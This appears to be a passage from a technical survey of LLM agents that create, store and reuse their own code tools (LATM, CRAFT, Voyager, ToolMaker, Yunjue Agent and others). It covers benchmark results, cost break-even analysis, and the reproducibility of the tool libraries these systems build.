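- **Other models involved:** the version and prompt of any judge, simulated user or simulated service, along with the judge's individual verdicts.
- **The results:** the outcome of every run of every task, from which others can compute pass^k themselves.

With these records, someone else can replay the original calls against the saved responses even after a service has closed. But a different agent will make calls that nobody recorded, so it will need the live service or a simulator. If the provider has retired the model, only its old output remains to study. This is a strong reason to include at least one model with public weights.

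Saved responses also can't show whether the agent still works today, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests over time. A developer who depends on outside services needs replays to check changes to the agent and fresh runs to find out whether the services have changed.

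## Writing a reusable tool from a few examples

The Python scripts that Claude writes to combine its tools are used for one request and then discarded. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this way of using tools, which they called CodeAct, on 17 models. At each step the model writes Python code instead of a JSON call. The code can call several tools, store their results in variables and loop over a list. An interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output or error message before writing more code.

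On single calls, where loops and variables don't help, code did better than both JSON and plain text for 8 of the 17 models. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, code was best or tied for best for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74% of these tasks with code, 54% with text and 52% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns per task with code. Some weaker models did worse with code, including Claude Instant, which solved 21% of the tasks with code and 32% with JSON.

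The benefit still varies between agents. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, a 2026 ablation study, restricted two coding agents to running code while they fixed bugs in real software projects. Codex cost 20% less than it did in the cheapest alternative setup, while Claude cost 14% more, though Claude's difference could be due to chance.

CodeAct keeps none of this code, so it does not create tools. Code for a single request has to work only once, with names and numbers the model already has. A function for later requests must take them as parameters, handle cases the model hasn't seen, and come with a description so that another model can call it. The function also has to be complete before it runs. Wang and colleagues criticise Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft by writing and storing whole functions, because it has to plan every step of making a stone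 sword in advance, while CodeAct can take one step, look at the result and then choose the next.

### Three examples to write it, three to check it

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, divided the work between two models. Their method, LATM, uses GPT-4 as the tool maker and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, as the tool user. The tool maker works once for each type of task:

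1. **Proposing.** It reads three questions with their answers and writes a general Python function for questions of that type. If the code doesn't run, it sees the error message and tries again.
2. **Checking.** It reads three more questions with answers and writes a test for each. A test turns the question into arguments, calls the function, turns the output into an answer and compares that with the correct one.
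3. **Wrapping.** It puts the function and the three conversions from the tests into a prompt for the tool user.

The tool user receives this prompt with a new question and writes a conversion in the same style, which takes one model call. Software then runs the code.

If a test fails in step 2, the tool maker rewrites the test's conversion code but leaves the function alone. This can help if the tool maker misread the question, but if the function itself is wrong, the whole attempt fails. Error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 attempts, so the check was more useful for filtering out bad functions. When GPT-3.5 was the tool maker, it failed mostly because its functions worked only for the examples it had seen.

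Passing three tests is still weak evidence that a function is reliable. A function that fails on one request in five will pass all three about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). To be 95% sure that a function fails on fewer than 5% of requests, a developer would need to see it pass 59 tests in a row.

### From a question to a function to a call

One of LATM's tasks, logical deduction, is to work out the order of five objects. In one question, a shelf holds a white, a green, a brown, a grey and an orange book. The grey book is right of the orange one, the green book is second from the right, and the brown book is right of the white one and left of the orange one. Which book is third from the left?

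GPT-4's function tries all 120 possible orders and returns the first that fits every clue. A condensed version looks like this:

```python
from itertools import permutations

def find_order(objects, clues):
    for order in permutations(objects):
        if all(clue(order) for clue in clues):
            return order
```

The call turns each clue into a small test of the books' order. Python counts positions from 0, so the second book from the right is at position 3.

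```python
books = ["white", "green", "brown", "grey", "orange"]
clues = [
    lambda o: o.index("grey") > o.index("orange"),
    lambda o: o.index("green") == 3,
    lambda o: o.index("brown") > o.index("white"),
    lambda o: o.index("brown") < o.index("orange"),
]
find_order(books, clues)[2]    # "orange"
```

Nothing in the function is specific to books or colours, so the tool user can apply it to runners in a race or fruit on a stall. But the tool user has to translate the clues correctly. If it leaves out the clue about the grey and orange books, the function returns white, brown, grey, green, orange, and the answer becomes "grey". The function gives no warning, because it stops at the first order that fits. A safer version would collect every order that fits and report an error if there were more than one.

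### What the tools did for accuracy

Cai and colleagues used six tasks, each with 240 held-out tests. The last two columns show how often each model, as tool maker, wrote a function that passed the check. The other columns show accuracy in per cent, always with functions written by GPT-4.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool | Made by GPT-4 | Made by GPT-3.5 |
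|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

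With the tools, GPT-3.5 averaged 95%, level with GPT-4. The remaining errors came mostly from how the models called the tools. `find_order` searches exhaustively, so it always produces the right order when given a complete and correct set of clues. On the bracket task, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

How hard a tool is to call also determines how cheap a model can use it. An older GPT-3 model, davinci, scored 99.6% on the remainder problems, where it only had to copy numbers into the arguments, but 11.6% on logical deduction.

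The baselines make the gains look larger than they were. On the remainder and scheduling tasks, the models without tools had to answer without writing out their reasoning. No baseline on any of the six tasks wrote and ran new code for each question. The experiment therefore shows that running code beats reasoning in text on these tasks, but not that reusing code beats writing new code for each question. Current models can write a sort or a search when they need one, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

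Anyone can still run the printed functions without the old models, but a new run of the tool maker might not produce them again.

### The dispatcher

In these experiments, each request was already paired with the right tool. For a mixed stream of requests, LATM adds a dispatcher, a cheap model that reads the request and the descriptions of all stored functions. If a function fits, the tool user calls it to answer the request. Otherwise, a strong model or a person solves the request directly, and the system stores the question with its answer. Once the system has enough similar cases, the tool maker writes a function from them.

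GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the dispatcher, picked the right function for 95% of requests drawn from the six tasks. In a second test, where some requests came from tasks without a tool, it correctly judged whether a new tool was needed 96% of the time. But the six tasks look nothing alike, so choosing among their tools was much easier than choosing among the near duplicates in Gorilla's catalogue.

Cai and colleagues tested the dispatcher's choices but did not test making tools from collected cases. Their tool maker always worked from correct answers. If GPT-4 had supplied them at its accuracy on each task, all six answers would have been right about 49% of the time for logical deduction ($0.888^6$) and 3% of the time for scheduling ($0.556^6$), assuming independent errors. One wrong answer could make a good function fail the check. A tool would help most on tasks that the strong model solves badly,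 but a person may have to supply the examples for those tasks.

### When a tool pays for itself

Let $M$ be the cost of making a tool, $d$ the cost of solving a request directly and $u$ the cost of solving it with the tool. Solving $n$ requests costs $nd$ directly and $M + nu$ with the tool, so the tool is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{M}{d - u}.$$

If $u$ is as large as $d$, the tool never pays for itself through cost alone.

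If a GPT-3.5 call costs 1 unit, a GPT-4 call costs 15. Making a LATM tool takes at least three GPT-4 calls, which gives $M = 45$, $d = 15$ and $u = 1$. The tool pays off with the fourth request (45/14 = 3.2). If only three in five attempts succeed, as with scheduling, the expected $M$ is 75 and the tool pays off with the sixth request. For 240 requests, LATM costs 285 units with $M = 45$, and GPT-4 alone costs 3,600. These figures ignore prompt length, and LATM's prompts include the function and its sample calls with every request.

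Nearly all of this saving comes from switching to a cheaper model. If GPT-4 used the tool as well, $u$ would also be 15, and the only possible benefit would be better answers. Using a tool can take more calls than solving the problem directly. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 paper that compared several such systems, counts two model calls per problem for CRAFT, described below, and three for TroVE, which builds its library as it goes.

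The cost of making a tool varies widely. *ToolSmith* (2026), a system that writes tools for agents that search text and images, produced 264 verified tools with $41.44 of GPT-5 calls, or about 16 cents each. CRAFT's 988 tools cost around $2,500 in 2023, or about $2.50 each. If each tool saves one cent per request, a ToolSmith tool recovers its cost after about 16 requests and a CRAFT tool after about 250.

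These figures assume that every tool is used often enough. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which tested agents on office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 53 tools across two benchmarks and used 26 of them in a later task. If half the tools are never used again, the other half have to make up for the work of creating all of them, which doubles $M$.

Tools also need upkeep. LATM's scheduling function takes two people's calendars, so someone has to extend it before it can handle a meeting of three. And a tool may make more mistakes than a direct solution, or fewer. Let $m$ be the average upkeep per request, $w$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $\Delta$ the tool's error rate minus the error rate of solving directly. The rule becomes

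$$n > \frac{M}{d - u - m - w\Delta},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The invented figures below use $M$ = $2.00, $d$ = $0.05, $u$ = $0.01 and $w$ = $1.00.

| Upkeep per request | Change in error rate with the tool | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 |
| $0.01 | None | 67 |
| $0.01 | 2 points higher | 200 |
| $0.01 | 3 points higher | never |
| $0.01 | 2 points lower | 40 |

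Small differences in reliability can thus outweigh the whole saving. On one benchmark in *Is Bash All You Need?*, GPT-5.5's calls to reused tools succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for its newly written code, although it reused only six tools there.

### Call, solve directly or create

For each request, an agent that can write tools should call a stored tool if one fits and uses fewer resources than solving the request directly, counting upkeep and errors. Otherwise it should solve the request directly, perhaps with code that it then throws away. It should create a tool only if it expects enough requests of the same kind for the savings to exceed the resources used to create it.

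Usually nobody knows how many requests will come. The ski-rental rule, a standard answer from computer science, is to solve requests directly until the extra cost of doing so reaches $M$, then make the tool. If the requests stop before that point, waiting was the right choice. If they continue, the total cost is $2M + nu$, compared with $M + nu$ for making the tool at once, so the agent never pays more than twice the minimum. With LATM's figures, the extra cost reaches $M$ after about three requests. LATM needs six examples, so it already waits long enough.

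Models do not make this choice well. *AllocBench* (2026) limited how many scripts an agent could write over a stream of tasks. Even the best models did not become more selective about which tools to create when the limit was tighter, although they could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract version of the problem. Further training on the abstract version did not always carry over to tool creation. For now, it seems safer for the surrounding software to count similar requests and apply the rule.

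### CREATOR: the general method first, the numbers second

LATM gives its tool maker several examples of a task. In *CREATOR*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a general function from a single question, because they expected the function itself to improve the answer. For example, the question might ask for the product of the $y$-coordinates of all points on the line $x = -3$ that are 10 units from (5, 2).

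In the creation stage, the model writes a function that takes any vertical line, distance and centre. In the decision stage, it reads that function and writes code that calls it with the line x = −3, the distance 10 and the centre (5, 2), then multiplies the results. In the execution stage, an interpreter runs the function and the calling code. The function returns 8 and −4, and the code multiplies them to get −32. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message in the rectification stage and may rewrite both the function and the call.

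In the main ablation, the model wrote the function and the call together. The table shows accuracy in per cent on competition maths (MATH), word problems about tables (TabMWP) and 2,000 questions the team built for the purpose (Creation Challenge). Where the team tried the model both with and without written reasoning, the table gives the better result.

| ChatGPT with | MATH | TabMWP | Creation Challenge |
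|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 37.9 | 75.2 | 32.7 |
| WolframAlpha, a fixed calculation tool | 43.0 | 79.6 | – |
| A one-off program, with repair | 53.9 | 87.3 | 62.0 |
| CREATOR, function and call together | 57.2 | 93.5 | 64.5 |
| CREATOR, function and call separate | 59.7 | 94.7 | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement over written reasoning came from running a program at all. Writing a function added a few points. Separating the function from the call added 2.5 and 1.2 points on two sets and lowered the score by 0.7 on the third. Qian and colleagues report 75.7% for CREATOR on their own questions, but that version received hints about the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs. The table shows results without hints, since the other methods had none.

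Repair raised accuracy by about 10% in relative terms. It starts only when the code fails to run, so a function that runs but returns the wrong number is left uncorrected. LATM's check does catch wrong answers, but LATM doesn't repair the function.

CREATOR normally discards its functions after use, but one experiment tested reuse. The team built 100 sets of three questions with different stories but the same underlying method, such as a profit calculation. When they gave the model a correct function from one question to use on the other two, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%. Thirty-nine sets improved and two got worse. This is a favourable test, because the questions were designed to share a tool and the team passed on only functions known to be correct. A working system would have to decide for itself which function fits a new question and whether that function is correct.

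### CRAFT: a library made from solved problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, built whole libraries in advance:

1. They sampled 3,000 problems, favouring those least like the ones already chosen. GPT-4 wrote code for the maths and table problems, and an existing system called ViperGPT wrote it for questions about images. They kept only solutions that gave the right answer.
2. GPT-4 generalised each solution by turning its specific names and values into parameters, and gave it a name and a description.
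3. GPT-4 then had to solve the original problem with the new function. If it failed, the team discarded the function.
4. Where several functions had the same name and number of arguments, GPT-4 chose the most widely useful one.

Step 3 checks less than LATM does because it uses only the problem that the function came from, so assumptions from that problem can survive. In the example in CRAFT's prompt to GPT-4, code that looks for a backpack to the right of a man becomes a function for any two objects. Like the original code, the function checks only the first reference object that the image software finds. If a picture shows two men and the backpack is beside the second, the function may answer "no".

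Step 4 also misses duplicates with different names. *ToolLibGen* (2025) instead groups functions into clusters. One agent merges each cluster, and another checks that the merged code still does what the original functions did.

To find a tool for a new problem, the model writes the name and description of a function that could help solve it. CRAFT compares the name, the description and the problem itself with the names, descriptions and original problems of the functions in its library. Each comparison produces a list of matching functions. CRAFT offers the model up to three functions that appear on more than one list. If there are none, the model writes its own code.

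The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results as percentages. GQA, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA contain questions about images, which the model could answer only by writing code that called image-recognition programs.

| Method | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | TabMWP | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off code | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| LATM | 29.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 30.3 |
| CREATOR, without repair | 34.3 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
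| CRAFT | 45.4 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 88.4 | 68.1 |
| CRAFT, keyword search (BM25) instead | 37.9 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 89.2 | 35.9 |
| CRAFT, without generalising | 37.1 | 31.0 | 28.0 | – | – |
| CRAFT, without matching names | 36.4 | 26.8 | 21.7 | – | – |
| CRAFT, without matching descriptions | 37.3 | 29.8 | 25.0 | – | – |
| CRAFT, without matching problems | 42.4 | 32.7 | 29.8 | – | – |

LATM scores only 9.3% on table problems because it applies one function to a whole dataset of different questions. The method works only when requests are of one type, as they are in the LATM paper's own six tasks.

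A library can also hurt performance. On algebra, using keyword search to retrieve CRAFT's own functions scored 22 points lower than using no library. Gorilla had the same weakness when retrieving documentation, and in both cases the retriever mattered as much as the tools.

The most informative ablation removed step 2, leaving a library of specific solutions that had not been generalised. This library still achieved more than 80% of CRAFT's gain over one-off code on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, but only about 20% on GQA. So on two of the three image sets, the model may have benefited mainly from seeing a correct solution to a similar problem, which it could adapt without calling a general function.

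With GPT-4 as the tool user, CRAFT's gains over one-off code on the image questions shrank from 10–18 points to 2–4 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that functions written by GPT-4 are less useful to GPT-4 itself.

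## Building and refining a tool library for one domain

LATM and CRAFT finish their tools before the tool user starts work. Other systems go on writing and revising tools while they work through the tasks of one domain, such as a game, a branch of science or financial research. Most of them follow the same cycle:

```text
library = empty, or a starting set of tools
for each task:
    tools = retrieve(task, library)
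    if the task needs something that no tool provides:
        repeat up to N times:
            code   = write or revise a function, using the last feedback
            output = run the code in a sandbox
            if the output passes a check: keep the code and stop
    answer = solve(task, tools + new code)
    add the new code to the library
now and then: merge duplicates and delete unused tools
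```

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which faulty code can't damage anything outside it. Every step can fail:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | A tool's description fits the task, but its code does something slightly different. |
| Notice a gap | The model overlooks a suitable tool and writes a near duplicate, or struggles on with tools that don't fit. |
| Write | The function works only for the current task, for example because it contains a city's name instead of taking it as an argument. |
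| Run | The sandbox lacks data that real tasks involve, or a file left by a failed attempt makes the next one seem to work. |
| Revise | The model changes the code until the error message disappears, but the result is still wrong. |
| Check and store | A weak check lets a wrong function in, and every later task that calls it repeats the mistake. |
| Merge and delete | The merged function drops a case that one of the originals handled, or the system deletes the only tool for a rare task. |

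Depending on the system, the check can use the state of a game, an error message, another model's opinion or a known correct answer.

### Feedback from a game

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, applied the cycle to Minecraft, a game without a set goal in which players gather materials and turn them into better equipment. GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on what the agent owns, what is nearby and what it has managed before. It then writes a function for the task and gets three kinds of feedback:

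- The game reports progress, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks.
- The code interpreter reports errors. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and then changed the code to make a wooden one.
- A second copy of GPT-4 compares the agent's state with the task, decides whether the agent succeeded and suggests what to change if it didn't.

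After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. If it succeeds, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the function, and the system stores the function under that description's embedding. For each new task it retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match a rough plan and the latest feedback from the game. New functions can call old ones. (Wang and colleagues call the functions skills, but they are callable tools.)

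In Voyager, a second GPT-4 can check whether the agent has, say, a golden sword. This is nearly as good as an answer key, which Voyager lacks, and few other domains offer such a clear test of success.

Wang and colleagues ran the agent with and without the library to measure what it contributes. The table shows the number of prompting rounds needed to reach each goal, averaged over three runs. The agent started with no possessions in the new world, but the full version kept its library.

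| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| *First world:* wooden tools | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tools | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tools | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tools | 102 (1 run of 3) | never |
| *New world:* diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2 runs of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library made little difference at first, when it was nearly empty, and helped most in the new world. It also helped AutoGPT, another agent, which splits a goal into smaller ones. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts in the new world on its own but succeeded in four of the 12 when it could use Voyager's functions.

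The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier agents, is almost no evidence that the library helps. AutoGPT took 92 rounds and Voyager without its library took 7, so the other parts of the system made it 13 times faster. With three runs per goal, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, and the diamond result comes from a single run.

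### Tools from published research code

Minecraft functions are short. Scientific work often depends on software that no model could write from scratch, such as a program trained on thousands of tissue images. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, had GPT-4o turn the code that researchers publish with their papers into tools. Their system, ToolMaker, receives a description of the task, a link to the code and a list of arguments with an example value for each. It then works as follows:

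1. An agent installs the software in a Docker container, a self-contained package of software that runs the same way on other machines. ToolMaker records every command that changes the container and saves a snapshot of the result.
2. The model explores the code, makes a plan and writes a Python function.
3. ToolMaker restores the snapshot and runs the function on the example values. The model judges whether the result is plausible and whether there are signs of an error.
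4. If the model isn't satisfied, an agent looks through the files and error messages for the cause. The model rewrites the function, summarises the failed attempt for later reference and returns to step 3.

Restoring the snapshot each time means that a function can't succeed just because an earlier attempt left a useful file behind.

Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, mostly from medical fields such as pathology, radiology and genomics. They wrote more than 100 unit tests, which are small programs that each check one aspect of a tool's behaviour. ToolMaker produced correct tools for 12 of the 15 tasks (80%), and they report that it did substantially better than the leading software-engineering agents. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

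The unit tests are much stricter than the check inside the loop. The loop ends as soon as GPT-4o judges one result plausible, and a user who runs ToolMaker on a new repository gets only this weaker check. There was also no fixed tool set to compare ToolMaker with, because it was meant to provide tools for jobs that had none.

*ToolRosella* (2026) tried a similar conversion on 122 repositories from 35 scientific fields. After repeated repairs, 61.5% of them worked, which gave 1,580 tools. Agents using these tools completed 84.0% of a set of scientific tasks. The conversion rate is lower than ToolMaker's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the repositories and criteria differ. ToolRosella's rate is probably a better guide to how often conversion will work on a typical repository.

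### Growing a library without an answer key

Three systems from 2026 build their tools while answering questions, without knowing the correct answers. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduced Test-Time Tool Evolution for science problems. The system splits a problem into steps and, for each step, looks for a stored tool whose description is close enough. If it finds none, the model writes a function, and the system checks the function's syntax, runs it and tests whether it makes sense for the subject.

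The system adds its own storage method to the cycle. It cuts each new function into its smallest useful parts, since a later problem may need only one of them. For example, a function that calculates the energy of light of a given colour might contain a unit conversion that many other problems need. The system stores a part only if its code scores below 0.8 for similarity to everything in the library, where 1 means identical. Once the library exceeds 500 tools, the system deletes those it has seldom used.

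The similarity rule can remove tools the library needs. A function that converts Celsius to kelvin differs from its reverse by one sign, so a measure of code similarity could easily classify them as duplicates. The system would still solve the current problem correctly, because it runs the new function before discarding it, but later problems would get the wrong conversion.

Lu and colleagues also released SciEvo, a collection of 1,590 questions and 925 tools that their system made. For this library they did use an answer key and kept only tools that helped reach a correct answer, so the released tools are probably better than those the system would accumulate in ordinary use.

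In *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe UCT, a system that turns a model's reasoning into tools. When the model needs a tool that doesn't exist, it writes a ticket that summarises the problem so far and what the tool should do. A separate loop receives only the ticket, so the debugging stays out of the main conversation. In this loop, the model writes the function and a test script. The function must pass the tests, which run in a sandbox, and a review by a second model, which checks the code and the test results. When no one is waiting for an answer, the system merges similar tools and discards those that fail often or go unused.

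Because the same model writes the function and its tests, a misunderstanding of the problem is likely to end up in both. The reviewer may catch the mistake, but it doesn't have the correct answer either.

On 959 questions about maths, science and images, the base model scored 60.2% without tools and 77.3% with tools from the build loop. Cleaning up the library by merging and discarding tools raised the score to 83.2%, a surprisingly large gain. The reviewer's contribution is harder to establish. Shen and colleagues report 69.1% without the reviewer, but that version's maths, science and overall scores are identical to those they list for CRAFT, the older system, so the two rows may come from the same run.

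Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the third system, Yunjue Agent, in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*. It starts with an empty library and covers a wider range of questions, from expert exams to financial research. One model chooses stored tools or requests new ones, another writes the new tools, and a third works on the question and can pause to request a missing tool. The system handles 16 questions at a time. After each batch, it merges each group of tools that do nearly the same thing into a single tool.

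Yunjue Agent revises tools using error messages and records of their use. Li and colleagues argue that tools suit this kind of learning because a program either succeeds or raises an error. However, a program can also return a wrong result without raising an error, a problem that also limits CREATOR's repairs.

### Measuring whether a library has stopped growing

If a domain needs only a limited number of tools, a good library should eventually stop growing. Li and colleagues track this with a measure they call evolutionary generality loss (EGL):

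$$\text{EGL}(t) = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_t}{u_1 + u_2 + \cdots + u_t}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tools the system created at step $i$, and $u_i$ is the number of tool calls it made. If the system stops creating tools but keeps calling them at a steady rate, the measure falls towards zero in proportion to $1/t$.

Because both sums run from the beginning, EGL rises or falls slowly when the rate of tool creation changes. Suppose a system has created 90 tools and made 10,000 calls, so its EGL is 0.0090. Then a new kind of question arrives, and the system creates 10 tools within the next 500 calls. That is more than twice the earlier rate, but EGL rises only to 100/10,500, or 0.0095.

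Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. The size of EGL's tool library levelled off after about 1,000 questions, but EGL created another burst of tools between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the subject shifted from mostly maths to the social sciences. The library ended with 97 tools. The earlier plateau therefore applied only to the kinds of question EGL had been given up to that point.

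EGL also doesn't measure whether the tools are correct. An agent that called a few supplied tools and never created any would get a perfect score of zero. Yunjue Agent's manager has long instructions to prefer existing tools and request new ones only when necessary, and such instructions lower EGL regardless of the tools' quality.

A better test measured accuracy, which is what a user cares about. The library was frozen at four points, and the system used each version to answer the same 200 questions without creating new tools. Accuracy rose sharply between the versions from 10% and 40% of the way through and only slightly after that, which agrees with EGL. When the system started on other question sets with the finished library instead of an empty one, it needed 8 new tools instead of 18 for a set of financial questions and none for two sets of Chinese questions. Accuracy on four new sets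 rose by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

### Learning from marked tasks

Sometimes the developer does have correct answers for a few tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20 such tasks per domain to improve an agent running on GPT-5-mini. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, edits the agent's role, working procedure, tools and memory. After each task, Claude reads the record of the run and the result from a test program, works out why the agent succeeded or failed, and proposes a change. After every few tasks, it combines the proposals and leaves out those that would help with only one task. The team then tests the finished agent on tasks that were not used to improve it.

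Some of the faults that Claude found needed a change in the agent's procedure rather than a new tool, and a system that can only create tools can't fix these well. When fixing software bugs, for example, the agent often saved its changes in a way that left its submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. A tool made sense for other faults, such as when the agent kept repeating the same checks on its output.

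Removing the combining step lowered scores by two to three points in the three domains where the team tested this, which suggests that edits based on single tasks tend to fit those tasks too closely. The method also needs a strong editor. When GPT-5-mini edited its own setup, in most domains the result was no better than agents designed by people.

### The gain over a fixed tool set

Most of these papers emphasise the gain over a model without tools, which doesn't help anyone choosing between created and supplied tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on that choice in *CAR*. They took a benchmark that supplies every tool its 995 questions need and removed the tools that only calculate or handle text, which a model could write itself. They then ran the same agent with and without tool creation. The table shows their result beside the closest comparisons for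 the other systems.

| System and test | Fixed alternative | Score with it (%) | Score with created tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Tool Evolution, chemistry | Library made for materials science | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution, physics | Library made for materials science | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| UCT, maths, science and images | Code interpreter | 49.2 | 83.2 |
| Yunjue Agent with GPT-5, 200 expert questions | Python interpreter | 40.0 | 47.5–51.5 |
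| ReCreate, average of 13 test sets | Best agent designed by people | 60.1 | 66.2 |
| CAR, tools missing | Same agent, tool creation off | 50.1 | 53.9 |

UCT's 34-point lead over the version with the code interpreter probably overstates the benefit of stored tools. That version scored 30% in science, while the study's two models scored 45% and 79% with no tools, so something other than the lack of stored tools must have lowered its score. UCT led CRAFT by 14 points when both ran on the same model.

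Yunjue Agent's result is more believable, and it has a likely explanation. The Python interpreter ran without errors on 82% of calls, and the stored tools on more than 99%. An agent that writes new code for every step makes new mistakes, and the error messages accumulate in its context. A stored tool has already been debugged, so it should at least run. But each score is based on only 200 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

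ReCreate's six points don't all come from tools. LIVE, which adds tools but leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, averaged 60.6% in the same comparison, barely more than the best human design. ReCreate's lead also varies a lot between test sets. It was six points over the next best method on NumPy programming problems, but only one or two tasks on each of the two sets of software bugs.

In CAR's ablation, tool creation added 3.8 points when tools were missing, but 4.1 points when the tool set was complete, so the gain can't come only from replacing missing tools. Part of this result may be noise. A function written for the question at hand may also be easier to use than a supplied one, even if both would do the job.

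Excluding UCT, created tools added between three and twelve points. These comparisons don't show how much of that gain came from reusing stored tools on later tasks, and some earlier systems, such as TroVE and the theorem prover LEGO-Prover, rarely reused theirs.

### Why a rebuilt library comes out different

The order of the tasks can change which tools a system ends up with, even if the model always writes the same code for each task. Suppose three tasks lead to functions A, B and C, and the system rejects any function that is more than 0.8 similar to a stored one. B is 0.85 similar to both A and C, while A and C are only 0.6 similar to each other. If the task for B comes first, the system stores B and rejects the other two. If the tasks come in the order A, B, C, it stores A and C and rejects B.

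The effect of this on accuracy is clearer for agents that store written advice than for those that store tools. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods in which an agent writes down lessons after each web-browsing task and consults them later. One method, ReasoningBank, improved the agent's score by 1.5 points when the tasks of the WebArena benchmark came in their usual order. When the tasks were shuffled, the agent scored 4.5 points lower than with no memory. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, which lets the agent learn from successes first, but users' requests don't arrive in such an order.

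Reordering the learning episodes can also change which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares methods that revise an agent's skills and changes only the order of five episodes. SkillOpt came first in the original order, SkillBoost in the reversed order, and a third method in another order. A comparison that uses a single order could therefore favor any of the three.

Chance in the model's output is a second cause, and the cycle can amplify it. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found that scores varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases. In one example, the benchmark's map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent then estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method. The earlier a run saved it, the more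 often the agent later used it instead of the website's route planner. A tool library could spread a bad shortcut in the same way, as a function whose name makes it look reliable.

Such variation is easy to miss. Li and colleagues report that Yunjue Agent's accuracy, as judged by a model, varied by only 0.1 to 0.6 points over three runs. It is unclear whether they built three libraries or had the judge mark the same answers three times. They acknowledge that the tools vary between runs and that the order of questions affects how the library develops.

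The tool library also depends on which model creates it. On the same set of web-research questions, Yunjue Agent scored 73.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 70.6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 created 75 tools, while Gemini created either 16 or 34 (the paper's tables give different counts). Once a provider retires a model, nobody can rebuild the library that model created.

However, different libraries can produce similar scores, so reproducing a score is more realistic than reproducing a library. *RRSI* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the software around an agent. When its developers repeated the entire search from scratch, the two finished agents differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine test sets. Two runs are few, but they show that such a process can be fairly repeatable. When Yunjue Agent started from two different libraries, 71% of the new tools it made for one set of questions overlapped in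 function across the runs, although their code usually differed.

### What a released library makes possible

Li and colleagues published Yunjue Agent's code, its finished tools and the full records of its runs, and they call the system fully reproducible. Anyone can read the tools, test them on new cases and look for functions that contain the answer to a test question. Others can also use the records to check the tool and call counts and calculate EGL. They can freeze the library and compare models that use it, as with any fixed tool set.

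The published score of 48.0% on Humanity's Last Exam came from a library that started empty and changed after every batch, not from the finished version. Repeating that run would therefore require a copy of the library from each stage. Running the finished library on the same questions would be an easier test, because the system developed the tools on those questions.

The tools may also stop working. Yunjue Agent's most used tools search the web and fetch pages, so their results change over time, like those of any live service. Other tools depend on software packages whose next version may behave differently. ToolMaker's container snapshots guard against package changes by preserving the installed versions.

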